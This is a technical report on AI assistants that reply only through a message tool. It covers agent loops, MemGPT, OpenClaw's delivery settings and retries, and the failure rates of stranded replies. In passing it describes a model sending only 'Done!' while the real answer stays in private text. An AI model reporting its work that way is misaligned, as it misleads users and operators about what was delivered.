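# AI assistants that reply only through a message tool

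## How an assistant normally replies, and what changes when it must use a tool

Most AI assistants write an answer, and the surrounding software puts it on the screen. In tool-only delivery, users read only what the assistant passes to one designated tool, such as a function that posts a chat message or sends an email. Anything else the assistant writes stays inside the system. This appeals to builders because an assistant that works through many steps produces a lot of text that users don't need, and because software can check, change or stop every message in one place before anyone reads it. Ronacher (2025), in *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, describes a system of this kind that he helped build. Its output tool sends an email, and users usually don't see the intermediate messages. His account is an engineer's report without measurements, as is much of the direct evidence on the subject.

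### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the input into tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text), the model generates new tokens one at a time, and software turns those back into text. The model has no direct connection to a screen, a database or a mailbox. It can take account of an earlier exchange only if that exchange is included in the input again.

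That input, the prompt, includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the assistant's operator, such as whom the assistant serves, what it may do and how it should sound. Vendors label these parts differently. In the format on which OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, the "developer" message carries what most people call the system prompt, while the "system" message carries settings such as the current date. When instructions in this format conflict, the system message ranks first, then the developer's, then the user's, with tool output near the bottom.

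A tool call is a structured request in the model's output. It names a tool and gives the arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation of labelled fields. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software carries out the request and sends back the result.

Engineers call that other software the harness. It sends the model its input, runs the tool calls and controls what users see. It does this in a cycle called the agent loop. In the version described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a model's response can contain text, tool calls or both. If it contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, returns the result and calls the model again. If it contains only text, the loop ends and that text becomes the final result. In this report, a direct reply is ordinary text that the harness shows to the user.

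### A refund question, answered directly

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether the refund for order 4417 has gone through. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the definition of a `lookup_order` tool, and the question. The model's response contains the text "I'll check that order" and a call to `lookup_order` with the argument `{"order_id": "4417"}`.

The harness queries the shop's database and adds the record to the prompt. The record lists a £38 refund, approved on 3 March and due on the card by 10 March, and an internal note that a fraud review ended on 2 March. The harness then calls the model again, and it responds, "We approved your refund of £38 on 3 March. It should reach your card by 10 March." This response contains no tool call, so the loop ends and the harness shows the text to the customer.

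Those two sentences were the reply because of their position, so the model did not have to mark them as such. Bolin describes the same convention in Codex, where a closing message to the user signals that the agent has finished and returns control to the person. The closing message can also be a question.

### The same question with a message tool

Under tool-only delivery the operator adds a second tool to the list, with a definition like this one:

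```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Sends a message to the customer. The customer reads nothing else you write.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": {"type": "string", "description": "The message, in plain sentences."}
    },
    "required": ["text"]
  }
}
```

The model sees this definition but not the code behind it, so the description has to explain the whole arrangement. For example, in *ai-agent 0.88.0*, a software package for building agents, the instructions for a comparable tool state that "the reply they actually read comes through SendUserMessage". This rule applies even when the user has only typed "hi" or "thanks".

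The lookup goes as before. The second response is where the two versions part. The model now writes a note, "Fraud review over, refund live. Give date and amount only," and beside it a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "text": "We approved your refund of £38 on 3 March. It should reach your card by 10 March."
  }
}
```

The harness can then apply a filter, a check that passes, changes, rejects or holds the message. If the message passes, the harness posts it and returns a result such as "delivered". Because the response contained a tool call, the loop continues. On the third call the model writes "Customer informed," with no tool call, so the loop ends. This final text reaches nobody, whereas in the first version it was the answer. Text that the model writes outside the message tool under tool-only delivery is called private text.

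| Text in the trace | With a direct reply | Under tool-only delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll check that order." | Visible in some products, as a progress note | Private |
| The order record, with its fraud note | Hidden | Hidden |
| "Fraud review over, refund live…" | Absent | Private |
| "We approved your refund of £38…" | Visible, as the closing text | Visible, as the argument of `send_message` |
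| "Customer informed." | Absent | Private |

The customer reads the same two sentences either way, but the second route takes three model calls instead of two. A harness can avoid the extra call by ending the loop once the message is delivered. Still, Anthropic says each tool call adds at least one round trip, and advises against using tools for one-off questions that involve no action. The basic loop also doesn't force the model to call `send_message`. If the model puts the refund answer in its closing text, as it normally would, the answer becomes a stranded reply that the customer never receives.

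Private text differs from a model's reasoning, although users see neither. Many current models generate a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the response. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns against ever showing it to users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. Private text, by contrast, is ordinary output that would have appeared on the screen in another harness.

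### What style covers, and three places to constrain it

Style means tone, wording, length, layout and what a message leaves out. The refund message could open with "Great news!" or with the bare fact. It could say "refund" or "credit reversal", run to two sentences or eight, and use prose or bullet points. What it leaves out matters because the shop would still object to a message that mentioned the fraud review, however warm, brief and well laid out it was.

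A model's default manner comes from its training. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model's default as "efficient, direct, and task-oriented" and suggests that operators of customer-facing products specify warmth if they want it. Operators can counteract such defaults but not remove them. Training can also affect some kinds of output differently from others. OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss chain of thought to the safety standards of the final answer. Anthropic publishes the exact definitions of a few common tools and has optimised its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with them; it reports that the models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. These examples don't concern tone, but together they give some reason to doubt that a manner learned in ordinary replies will carry over fully into the argument of an operator's custom tool.

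The operator's instructions come next, in the system prompt or the tool's description. Even one sentence giving the model a role affects its behaviour and tone, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Operators can also use some API settings, such as the verbosity setting in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. It sets a general range of length, and instructions from the operator or the user can still adjust the output within that range.

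Instructions make a result more likely but don't guarantee it. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, wanted the model to ask multiple-choice questions in a set text format so that the interface could make them clickable. The model could usually produce the format, "but not reliably". It sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the structure. Instructions can also contradict each other as they accumulate. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that single requests contained contradictory directions about code comments. The company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. Those evaluations test code, so the result is weak evidence about whether an operator could drop instructions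 on tone.

The remaining option is to change the interface software, which the Claude Code team eventually did. The team gave the model a tool for asking questions. When the model called it, a form opened and the loop paused until the user answered. Anthropic reports that the outputs "worked well" but gives no figures. The tool helped with the structure of the questions, which is easier to fix than a curt tone.

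Interface software can also act on a message's content. Before a tool call runs, an application built on Anthropic's agent software can approve it, change its arguments, or reject it and send the model an explanation, which the model may adjust to. A check at this point runs on every message that passes through, whether or not the model followed its instructions. For example, the shop could reject any message containing the word "fraud". That rule would miss a message that says "additional security checks", so running a check on every message doesn't guarantee that it will catch every message it should.

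Tool-only delivery adds a point at which software can act. Training and the prompt still influence the reply, because they shape how the model writes the argument of `send_message`. A harness can also hold back and inspect a direct reply, so the benefit of checking is not entirely due to the message tool.

### Which text is the reply?

In a plain chat, the assistant answers each message with one message, so there is little doubt about which text is the reply. Bolin points out that an agent, Codex, could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and text can accompany any of them. Some of this text announces the next step (OpenAI calls this a preamble), some reports progress, and some is closer to the model's notes. In coding work, the main product may be a set of edited files, and the closing text may be only a notice that they exist.

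One solution is to label the text. For long-running work, OpenAI recommends a field named `phase`, set to `commentary` for intermediate updates and `final_answer` for the finished answer. If an application drops the label when it passes the conversation back to the model, a preamble can be mistaken for the final answer, and the refund customer would read only "I'll check that order".

The gpt-oss format also mixes text meant for users with text that isn't. It sorts output into three channels. The `final` channel is for users and the `analysis` channel is not, but `commentary` contains most tool calls as well as an occasional preamble that OpenAI intends users to see. A harness that hides the whole `commentary` channel therefore hides the preamble, while one that shows the whole channel exposes raw tool requests.

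Correctly labelled text can still be hard to read. The model writes its final message with the full history of the task in its input, but the user may have read none of that history. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that on longer tasks the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into the final answer. It suggests instructing the model to treat that answer as the user's first look at the work, since the interface collapses earlier updates once the answer appears.

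Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, the Japanese edition of its prompting guide for the Claude Fable 5.1 model, covers a related mismatch. It advises operators to tell the model when their product hides tool output, because otherwise the model may run a command to "show" the user something that never reaches the screen. The English edition, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, covers the opposite problem, in which the model writes little or no text between tool calls, and recommends asking for progress updates.

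Tool-only delivery replaces these conventions with the rule that the reply is whatever the message tool delivered. An operator can then establish exactly what the customer received, but that message may not contain the answer. The instructions in *ai-agent 0.88.0* warn of the case where the assistant writes the real answer in plain text and sends only "done!" through the tool.

Developers have not agreed on whether assistants should reply only through a message tool. OpenClaw, an agent platform, offers this as a setting, while Letta, whose early MemGPT agents sent every message through a tool, now recommends direct replies for the latest reasoning models. The choice depends partly on whether requiring the tool gives operators more control over what users read than good instructions and a check on ordinary replies would. It also depends on how often the requirement keeps answers from reaching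 users, and how much it worsens reasoning and prose or slows replies.

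## How replies are routed through a message tool

The `send_message` tool in the refund example took only the text as an argument and didn't change the agent loop. Working systems differ from that example in what the operator tells the model, what the user can see, what ends the turn, and what the tool accepts besides text. The end of the turn needs the most explanation because, in an ordinary loop, a response without a tool call both delivers the answer and stops the agent. When a tool delivers the answer instead, the builder must decide separately how the agent stops.

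### Ending a turn when every action is a tool call

MemGPT (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, was designed to solve a memory problem. The models available at the time could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the start of a long conversation eventually dropped out of the prompt. MemGPT gave the model functions for moving text between the prompt and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. The model's instructions explained the kinds of memory, the functions, and how control passed between the model and the software. MemGPT treated whatever the model generated as a function call.

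Replies took the same route. Letta, the company that maintains MemGPT, describes an assistant message in this design as a call to a special `send_message` tool. MemGPT also added two arguments to its tools. One, `thinking`, held the model's reasoning, which models of the time did not produce on their own. The other, `request_heartbeat`, asked the harness to call the model again once the tool had run. For the refund question, the first call would look roughly like this (the wording is invented):

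```json
{
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "arguments": {
    "thinking": "I can't answer without the order record.",
    "order_id": "4417",
    "request_heartbeat": true
  }
}
```

The harness fetches the record, adds it to the prompt and, because of the last argument, calls the model again. The model then replies:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "thinking": "Refund approved. Give the date and amount only.",
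    "message": "We approved your refund of £38 on 3 March. It should reach your card by 10 March."
  }
}
```

This call contains no `request_heartbeat`, so MemGPT delivers the message and stops, which Packer and colleagues call a yield. The refund now takes two model calls, the same number as with a direct reply, and the model never writes a leftover line like "Customer informed." However, the reasoning and the message are arguments in the same tool call, so the harness has to deliver the message and withhold the reasoning.

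Every MemGPT response was a tool call, so the usual stopping signal, a response without a tool call, never appeared. MemGPT therefore needed a flag such as `request_heartbeat` to control whether the agent kept running. Letta explains that this flag was false unless the model changed it, so agents stopped by default. ReAct, an earlier design in which the model writes a thought and then an action, instead lets the agent run until it announces that it has finished.

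That default suits an agent that spends most of its time waiting. In MemGPT, the model runs in response to an event, which can be a message from the user, a notice that the user has logged in or finished uploading a document, a warning that the prompt is nearly full, or a timer. The agent handles the event, then waits for the next one. If the model omits the flag, it stops too early, which is less serious than never stopping but can still leave a task half done.

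In some experiments, agents stopped early. Packer and colleagues gave the model 140 key-value pairs in which a value could itself be a key, so finding the final value took up to four lookups. MemGPT running on GPT-4 found the final value at every depth. With GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, accuracy began to fall at two levels of nesting because the models made too few lookups, despite instructions in capital letters to keep searching. In a separate test on documents, MemGPT often stopped paging through search results before it reached the end. The experiments did not include a version that continued by default, so we can't separate the effect of stopping by default from the models' own tendency to stop early.

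The design also depended on the model being good at tool calls. GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4 on the document test, which the paper attributes to GPT-3.5's limited ability to call functions. The advantage was that operators could apply Letta's tool rules, which force tool calls to follow a set pattern, to messages as well as other actions. For example, an operator could in principle require an order lookup before any message to a customer. Letta has since deprecated both `send_message` and the heartbeat.

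### Working out of sight until there is something to email

Ronacher's agent keeps the ordinary loop and adds an email tool, with a prompt that tells the model when to use it. He stresses that the agent "does not represent a chat session", and his description shows why a chat window would suit it poorly. Most of his agents work by writing and running code, and their tools share a virtual file system. One step might generate images, and a later one might pack them into a zip archive. Users would find it tiresome to receive emails describing every step.

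Sending the email is separate from ending the turn. The model can end its turn without calling the output tool, so the harness records whether a call was made. If there was no call, the harness reopens the turn by adding a message encouraging the model to make one.

An email also needs an address and usually a subject line. The builder can have either the model or the harness fill these in, and Ronacher doesn't say which he chose. If the model supplies the address, it can send the message to the wrong person.

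He does describe a use for the result that a tool call returns to the model. Whenever a tool runs, his harness can add a reminder of the overall objective or of which tasks remain. The result of a message tool call could include the same kind of reminder. After an agent sends a progress report, for example, the result could contain the word "delivered" and a list of unfinished tasks.

### Choosing silence in a group chat

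In a group chat, it may be best for the agent not to reply at all. The *Groups* page of OpenClaw's documentation covers this case in detail. OpenClaw connects an agent to its owner's accounts on services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord. On WhatsApp the agent has no account of its own, so it posts from the owner's.

OpenClaw's `visibleReplies` setting controls how replies are delivered. Under `automatic`, the default for ordinary group requests, OpenClaw posts the model's final text to the room. The model can still call the message tool to send files and images, which can't accompany the final text. Under `message_tool`, the final text stays private and the model has to call `message(action=send)` to post an answer. The operator can apply `message_tool` to group chats alone or to every chat. OpenClaw recommends it for models that reliably call the tool when they need to reply, and `automatic`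 for those that don't.

The stricter mode has exceptions. Slash commands always produce a visible response. A plugin that has taken over a thread posts its own replies there without the message tool. If the operator's other settings make the message tool unavailable, OpenClaw goes back to posting final text so that the user still gets an answer. Because of these exceptions, `message_tool` doesn't guarantee that every message in the room has passed through the tool, and a filter attached only to the tool would miss the ones that haven't.

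In both modes the model ends the turn by writing its final text, and the setting determines whether anyone sees it. In either mode, an accepted group request should normally get a reply. If the model writes a substantive answer without calling the tool, OpenClaw makes a limited attempt to recover it. To stay silent, the model therefore has to write only `NO_REPLY`. For example, if a colleague in a support channel writes "thanks, that's sorted" to the agent, the model can write `NO_REPLY` to end the turn without posting.

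The token also discards anything the model wrote during the turn but hadn't sent, so the documentation advises sending any confirmation before using the token. OpenClaw doesn't treat empty output as deliberate silence and still tries to recover a reply. The agent's prompt explains the token in external groups but omits it in direct messages, where silence is rarely appropriate.

For rooms where the agent should follow the whole conversation but join in only occasionally, OpenClaw recommends combining `message_tool` with a setting that treats any message that doesn't mention the agent as a "room event". The agent reads the event and can update its memory, but it posts nothing unless it calls the tool. Messages that mention the agent still count as requests. This setup replaces an older pattern in which the model had to answer `NO_REPLY` to each message that didn't concern it.

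When silence is the default, people in the room can't tell whether the model skipped the tool call by mistake or stayed silent on purpose. If the model writes final text for a room event without calling the tool, the OpenClaw harness keeps the text private and logs that it suppressed a delivery. Its troubleshooting advice is to check those logs when a room shows typing but no message. Operators still can't tell from a log entry whether the text was meant for the room or written as a note.

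### Several messages in one turn

Claude Code has a mode in which the assistant replies through a message tool, though Anthropic's documentation mentions it only briefly. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.1.101, released in April 2026, made "brief mode" retry once when Claude answers in plain text instead of a structured message. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists the options for starting Claude Code from a command line but includes none for brief mode.

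The details come from a third party's copy of leaked code. The package *ai-agent 0.88.0*, whose description mentions the Claude Code source leak as its inspiration, reproduces a prompt for a tool named `SendUserMessage`, formerly `Brief`. The text is not Anthropic's documentation, but it is reasonable evidence of how the tool worked at one point. It is weak evidence of how the tool works now, since the product may have changed after the leak.

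According to this prompt, text outside the tool remains visible in a detail view, but the model should assume that nobody will open it. In Ronacher's agent, by contrast, users usually can't see the intermediate text. If the refund assistant worked the way this prompt describes, checking only its message wouldn't stop a customer from opening the detail view and reading "Fraud review over, refund live."

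The tool accepts formatted text, paths to files such as images and logs, and a `status` label. The model sets the label to `normal` when it is answering the user and to `proactive` when it starts the exchange, for instance when a scheduled task has finished or it needs a decision from the user. The prompt tells the model to label honestly because "downstream routing uses it", but doesn't explain how. One plausible use is to send a phone notification for a proactive message but not for an answer to someone who is already looking at the screen. If so, a wrong label could cause an unwanted interruption or a missed warning.

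Under the prompt, a model doing longer work should send several messages. It first acknowledges the request in one line, then works, and sends the result at the end. In between, it may report a decision or a surprise, but it should leave out filler such as "running tests...". Sending a message can't end the turn in this design, because the model sends the first one before it starts work. Under MemGPT's default, a model that wrote "On it" without requesting a heartbeat would have stopped there. The prompt also specifies that messages should be short and address the user as "you".

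Adding or removing the message tool mid-session is too weak a signal to the model, according to a programmer's comment in *source dump of claude code*, another unofficial copy of the leaked code. The model may keep writing plain text "from inertia", or keep calling a tool that is no longer available. The code therefore adds an explicit reminder to the next turn. The comment includes no figures, but it suggests that earlier replies in the conversation, as well as the list of tools, influence where the model puts its next reply.

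### Requiring a call every turn

A builder can also make the call compulsory, as *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does in a test of travel planning. GPT-4o plays a traveller who starts with a vague request and gradually reveals preferences. The model under test does everything through one tool, `interact_with_env`. The tool's `thought` argument holds reasoning, as `thinking` did in MemGPT. Its `choice` argument takes one of three values: `action` to talk to the traveller, `search` to query a database of invented flights and hotels, or `answer` to submit a recommendation. The `content` argument holds the question, query or recommendation, and the system prompt explains the format for each.

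UserBench uses an API setting, known as a forced tool call, that requires the model to respond with a tool call. The model has up to 20 turns, but if a response lacks a tool call despite this setting, the environment ends the interaction at once. Ending the interaction suits a benchmark because it makes clear what counts as a failure. In a customer service product, it would cut off a customer's conversation over a small mistake.

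Forcing a model to call a tool doesn't force it to send a message. A model in UserBench could satisfy the rule by searching on every turn and never speaking to the traveller. When it does speak, the message may be of little use. In the main test, 82% of GPT-4o's searches were valid, but only 28% of its messages asked a concrete question about a preference that the traveller actually had. None of the eleven models, all from 2024 and 2025, exceeded 34%. The measure is harsh because it counts ordinary conversation against the model, along with specific questions on points where the traveller has no preference. UserBench applied the forced call throughout, so its scores can't show whether forcing the call made the questions better or worse.

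### Why builders choose a message tool

| Design | What the model learns from its instructions | What the user sees | What ends the turn | What the tool accepts besides text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | How control, memory and each function work | Text passed to `send_message` | Any call without `request_heartbeat` | Reasoning, a request to continue |
| Ronacher's agent | When to use the output tool | An email | The model finishing, though the harness may reopen the turn | Not described |
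| OpenClaw, `automatic` | How to stay silent in groups | Final text, plus anything sent by tool | Final text or `NO_REPLY` | Files and images |
| OpenClaw, `message_tool` | To reply through `message(action=send)` | Tool messages, with a few exceptions | Private final text or `NO_REPLY` | Files and images |
| `SendUserMessage`, from leaked text | To assume that users read nothing else | Tool messages, with the rest in a detail view | Not described, but sending a message does not end it | A status label, file paths |
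| UserBench | The environment's rules and the format of each choice | The `content` of an `action` call | A response with no tool call, or the 20-turn limit | Reasoning, a choice of action |

Long background work is one reason to route replies through a message tool. A direct reply makes most sense when someone has just asked something. If a timer started the agent, or the user left an hour ago, the closing text has no obvious reader. With a message tool, the agent can report once, several times or never, and it can use a label like `proactive` to signal to the harness that the user isn't expecting a message.

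Assistants can also use tools to send emails and phone notifications. An email fits naturally into a tool call because it has an address and perhaps an attachment. The user may read it hours later, away from any screen that shows the agent's work. Claude Code gained a comparable tool in April 2026, when Anthropic let Claude send notifications to a user's phone if the user has turned the feature on.

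These reasons support having a message tool, but they don't require every reply to go through it. OpenClaw's `automatic` mode uses the tool for attachments and still posts the final text. An agent's working notes can also be hidden without a message tool. Claude Code's focus mode shows the user only the final message, and Anthropic reports that Claude now writes more self-contained summaries there because it accounts for what the user can see.

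Shared chat rooms provide a better argument for the strict rule. A model can stay silent under either of OpenClaw's modes, but if it forgets to write `NO_REPLY` under `automatic`, it posts an unwanted remark to everyone in the room, whereas if it forgets to call the tool under `message_tool`, it posts nothing. A missed reply does little harm in a busy room, where most messages need no answer from the agent, but it is worse than an unwanted remark for the customer waiting to hear about a £38 refund.

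## When the model fails to call the message tool

When a model can reply only through a message tool, it can do everything a user asked and still leave them without an answer. The usual cause is a stranded reply, but other faults look much the same to the user and need different fixes. The table shows how each fault would affect the customer who asked about order 4417.

| Failure | What the customer sees | What the log shows |
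|---|---|---|
| Stranded reply, with no call to `send_message` | Nothing, perhaps after a typing indicator | The answer in private text and no message call |
| A call that says only "Done!" | "Done!" | A successful message call, with the answer in private text |
| Duplicate message | The refund date twice | Two deliveries of the same text |
| Empty turn | Nothing | No message call and no closing text |

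### Symptoms and causes

A stranded reply may produce no error. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes the symptom in a group chat: someone mentions the agent, the typing indicator appears and nothing follows, although the same agent answers direct messages normally. The log shows `dispatch complete (queuedFinal=false, replies=0)`, which looks like a turn that finished properly. In early May 2026, OpenClaw pointed operators to a clearer sign, assistant text logged alongside `didSendViaMessagingTool: false`. The typing indicator makes the silence more confusing. At that time, OpenClaw started it immediately in tool-only rooms because the model might never write ordinary text to trigger it.

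Some models can write a good answer but don't follow the rule that they must send it through the tool. A model could also look for the tool under a name that isn't on its list. When Claude's command-line program runs the agent, the tool that OpenClaw's instructions call `message` is registered as `mcp__openclaw__message`, so OpenClaw explains both names in the system prompt.

If the model sends "Done!" but leaves the refund date in private text, the log looks normal because a message call succeeded. Counting messages won't reveal the problem, so a person or another model has to compare the customer's question with the message the customer received.

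Duplicates can come from the model or the harness. A model might send the refund date through the tool and then repeat it in its closing text. The customer sees only the first copy under tool-only delivery, but gets both if the harness also posts closing text. A harness might also resend a message after a timeout even though the first copy arrived. One change in OpenClaw's release list makes such uncertain losses visible "without resending", which avoids a possible duplicate but may leave a message undelivered. Suppressing duplicates can also drop replies that aren't duplicates. The same list includes a change to deliver final replies that quote short interim updates, which suggests that OpenClaw had been mistaking some of those replies for repeats.

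An empty turn gives the harness the least evidence of what the model intended. The model may have had nothing to add to a colleague's "thanks", or it may have stopped after reasoning, before writing a reply. In early May, OpenClaw counted an empty or reasoning-only turn as silence in groups that allowed silent replies, but as a failure in direct chats unless the operator had allowed silence there too. According to its changelog, version 2026.6.9 added retries for turns that broke off after reasoning alone and for turns that ended with no text after a tool call. OpenClaw now counts only an explicit `NO_REPLY` as deliberate silence, so the harness can treat any other empty result as a fault.

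Replies can also disappear after the model has produced them. In DEV Community's *When Mattermost agents looked silent, the real culprit was not replyToMode*, an engineer describes several OpenClaw agents that appeared to stop answering on Mattermost, a workplace chat service. Their final messages contained a tag that made OpenClaw send them as thread replies, which that installation had disabled. Mattermost rejected the messages with an HTTP 400 error, so users saw no reply. OpenClaw (2026) reports fixing a related problem in version 2026.5.12, where replies sent correctly through the message tool disappeared in its own web chat and terminal interfaces. Choosing a model that calls tools more reliably would not have fixed either problem.

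A failed lookup can also leave the customer without a reply. If the shop's database is down, the model might receive an error from `lookup_order` and end its turn without telling the customer. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists a November change that made OpenClaw report these unanswered tool failures instead of ending the turn as a success. A maintenance release the same month removed the text of suppressed replies from detailed logs and kept only status information. This keeps notes like the one about the fraud review out of those logs, but makes it harder for an operator to tell whether the missing text was an answer.

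### Ronacher's reminder

The harness Ronacher describes records calls to the output tool. If the model ends the loop without one, the harness adds a reminder and calls the model again. In the refund example, the prompt for this extra call would already contain the unsent sentence "We approved your refund of £38 on 3 March," so the model would only have to copy it into the tool's argument. The repair adds one model call to the turns that need it and almost no work to the others. Ronacher gives no success rate and doesn't say what happens if the model still fails to call the tool after the reminder. A builder who copies the design needs to limit the number of reminders, because repeated failures could keep the loop running indefinitely.

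The record shows that the model called the tool but not what the message contained, so an email with only "Done!" in it would pass the check. If the refund assistant sent a progress note such as "I'll check that order" through the tool and then wrote the answer as private text, the harness would also find a call on record and let the run end. A stricter harness could check whether the model has sent anything since its last lookup. This would catch the missing answer after the progress note, but not the "Done!" email.

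The reminder is also appropriate only if the user should get a message. That is a reasonable assumption for Ronacher's agent, which works in the background and eventually has something to report. In a group chat, the same reminder could lead the agent to answer a remark that needed no answer.

### OpenClaw's single retry

OpenClaw's procedure allows for that case. As OpenClaw documented it in October 2026, it applies when the operator has chosen tool-only delivery and the model ends a turn without sending its reply:

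1. OpenClaw keeps the closing text private.
2. It checks whether the turn qualifies for recovery. The turn must require a reply or a result for internal use. The length of the stranded text doesn't matter.
3. If the turn qualifies, OpenClaw prompts the model once more. The prompt asks it to send a reply if the user should see one, or to answer exactly `NO_REPLY` if no reply is needed.
4. If the model calls the message tool, the user receives the reply. If it answers `NO_REPLY`, the turn ends silently.
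5. If delivery still fails, or OpenClaw can't add the retry to its queue, it posts one system notice: "No answer was returned. Ask again if you still need one."

OpenClaw doesn't retry room events, turns where a reply is optional, turns that the model has already ended with `NO_REPLY`, or heartbeats, which are scheduled check-ins unrelated to MemGPT's flag of the same name. It also doesn't retry when the operator's rules forbid sending, since a retry would be pointless, or when the user has already received a reply in that turn, since a retry could produce a duplicate. The last exclusion means OpenClaw, like Ronacher's harness, wouldn't recover the refund date after the model had sent "Done!".

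OpenClaw keeps the retry prompt out of the saved conversation and doesn't store the failure notice as an assistant message, so later turns don't contain an instruction no user wrote or an apology the model never made.

OpenClaw never posts the stranded text itself, although that would be quicker than asking the model again. The documentation states this rule without explaining it, but the refund example suggests why it makes sense. The harness can't tell whether private text is a finished answer or a note such as "Fraud review over, refund live." Posting the text automatically could disclose the review to the customer and would bypass any filter on the message tool. With a retry, the model has to write a message for the user, which goes through the same checks as any other.

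The September 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration* described a narrower procedure, in which OpenClaw retried only "substantive" closing text. A short but complete answer such as "Yes, on 10 March" could therefore have been lost. When OpenClaw did retry, it asked the model to deliver the same reply and gave it no way to decline. If that failed, OpenClaw told the user that the assistant had generated a reply but couldn't deliver it. The October version covers short answers and doesn't tell the user that a reply existed, which is more accurate when the private text was only a note.

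The new `NO_REPLY` option creates another way to lose an answer. A model that has just written the refund date as private text may treat the question as answered and respond `NO_REPLY` to the retry. The turn would end with no message and no notice. OpenClaw publishes no figures on how often this happens. A builder could leave the option out of a customer service assistant, where every question needs a reply, but it is probably worth the risk in a busy group chat.

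Retrying only once, as Claude Code's brief mode also does, limits the delay and cost, but the retry relies on the same model that just failed to call the message tool.

### OpenClaw's change of default

OpenClaw briefly made tool-only delivery the default for group chats. A changelog entry from the end of April 2026, copied by changelogs-info, lists a new setting that let operators require the message tool in any chat. On 7 May, OpenClaw's documentation listed `message_tool` as the default for groups. By 24 May, OpenClaw had changed the default to `automatic`, which posts the model's closing text, but the beginners' introduction on the same page still listed the message tool as the default for group replies.

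OpenClaw's documentation gives no reason for the change. OpenClaw had already warned in the early May edition that the default depended on a model that reliably calls tools. In June, it advised operators to use `automatic` for weaker models that can't consistently call the tool, because they "can still answer normally" in that mode. Missed calls are therefore a plausible reason for the reversal, particularly since OpenClaw had no retry for stranded replies in May and kept the text private. This is an inference from the timing and the advice.

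Some operators may still have the earlier default without having chosen it. In early May, the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix` wrote `message_tool` into the settings of channels that had no value set. An explicit value overrides the default, so groups in those channels may have stayed in tool-only mode after the default changed. According to OpenClaw's October troubleshooting advice, a typing indicator followed by no reply occurs only where the settings explicitly contain `message_tool`, and one suggested fix is to remove the value.

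The reversal applied to groups. In direct chats, the default depends on the harness that runs the model, and the October documentation still describes the Codex harness as withholding closing text. OpenClaw's own web chat, however, automatically posts closing text for direct requests.

OpenClaw has changed the models it recommends for tool-only delivery as new ones have come out. Its documentation listed GPT 5.5 in late May and June, GPT-5.6 Sol in September and GPT-6 Astra in October. The recommendations have no published test results behind them, and they don't show that models from other companies do worse. In November 2025, Ronacher had found little success with the GPT family in his main loop and considered Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet the best tool callers available, but he still needed the reminder.

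### How often replies go missing

Neither Ronacher nor OpenClaw gives a rate for missed calls. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports related counts from an experiment on structured output. Fan gave models 100 competition maths problems and a tool for submitting answers. When the tool was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it in 8 of its 100 responses. GPT-4o, the larger model, combined text with a tool call in 70 of 100.

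The missing calls had little to do with ability at maths. Both models scored 57% in this condition, close to their free-text scores of 60% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini got 57 answers right while making only eight calls, so at least 49 correct answers would not have reached the user if the tool were the only way to reply.

These counts probably overstate the problem for current assistants. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are models from 2024, and maths problems differ from customer messages. The scoring also accepted answers in plain text, so ignoring the tool did not lower a model's score. Telling the model that the customer reads only what it sends through the tool would presumably increase the number of calls. Fan concludes that the ability to combine reasoning with a tool call depends on a model's capacity. This fits OpenClaw's advice to use stronger models, but two models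 from one company are thin evidence for a general rule. Forcing the call prevents these omissions, but it sharply reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

Even a low miss rate matters in a long conversation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model misses the call on 3% of turns and that every turn needs a reply. If *p* is the chance of a miss on each turn and *n* is the number of turns, the chance of losing at least one reply is:

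1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 50, this comes to 78%. Now suppose that a retry rescues 80% of the misses. The chance of losing a reply on any one turn falls to 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the chance of losing at least one in 50 turns falls to 26%. The same calculation for other invented miss rates gives:

| Miss rate per turn | 50-turn conversations that lose a reply, no retry | With a retry that rescues 80% |
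|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 39% | 10% |
| 3% | 78% | 26% |
| 10% | 99% | 64% |

To keep affected conversations below 5%, a builder would need to lose no more than about one reply in a thousand after retries. The average number of lost replies looks less alarming. At a 3% miss rate, a 50-turn conversation loses 1.5 replies on average without the retry and 0.3 with it. Under OpenClaw's procedure, a failed retry would normally produce a notice, so the customer would at least know to ask again. The calculation leaves out messages that say only "Done!", which the retry can't detect.

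It also assumes that a miss on one turn doesn't affect the chance of a miss on the next. Misses may in fact cluster, because a model that has begun answering in plain text may continue to do so. In the extreme case, a 3% average could come from a model that misses every call in 3% of conversations and none in the rest. Far fewer customers would be affected, but each of them would receive nothing. A retry would probably help those customers less than the 80% figure implies, since it goes to the same model with nearly the same prompt.

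## What the tool-call format costs in reasoning and prose

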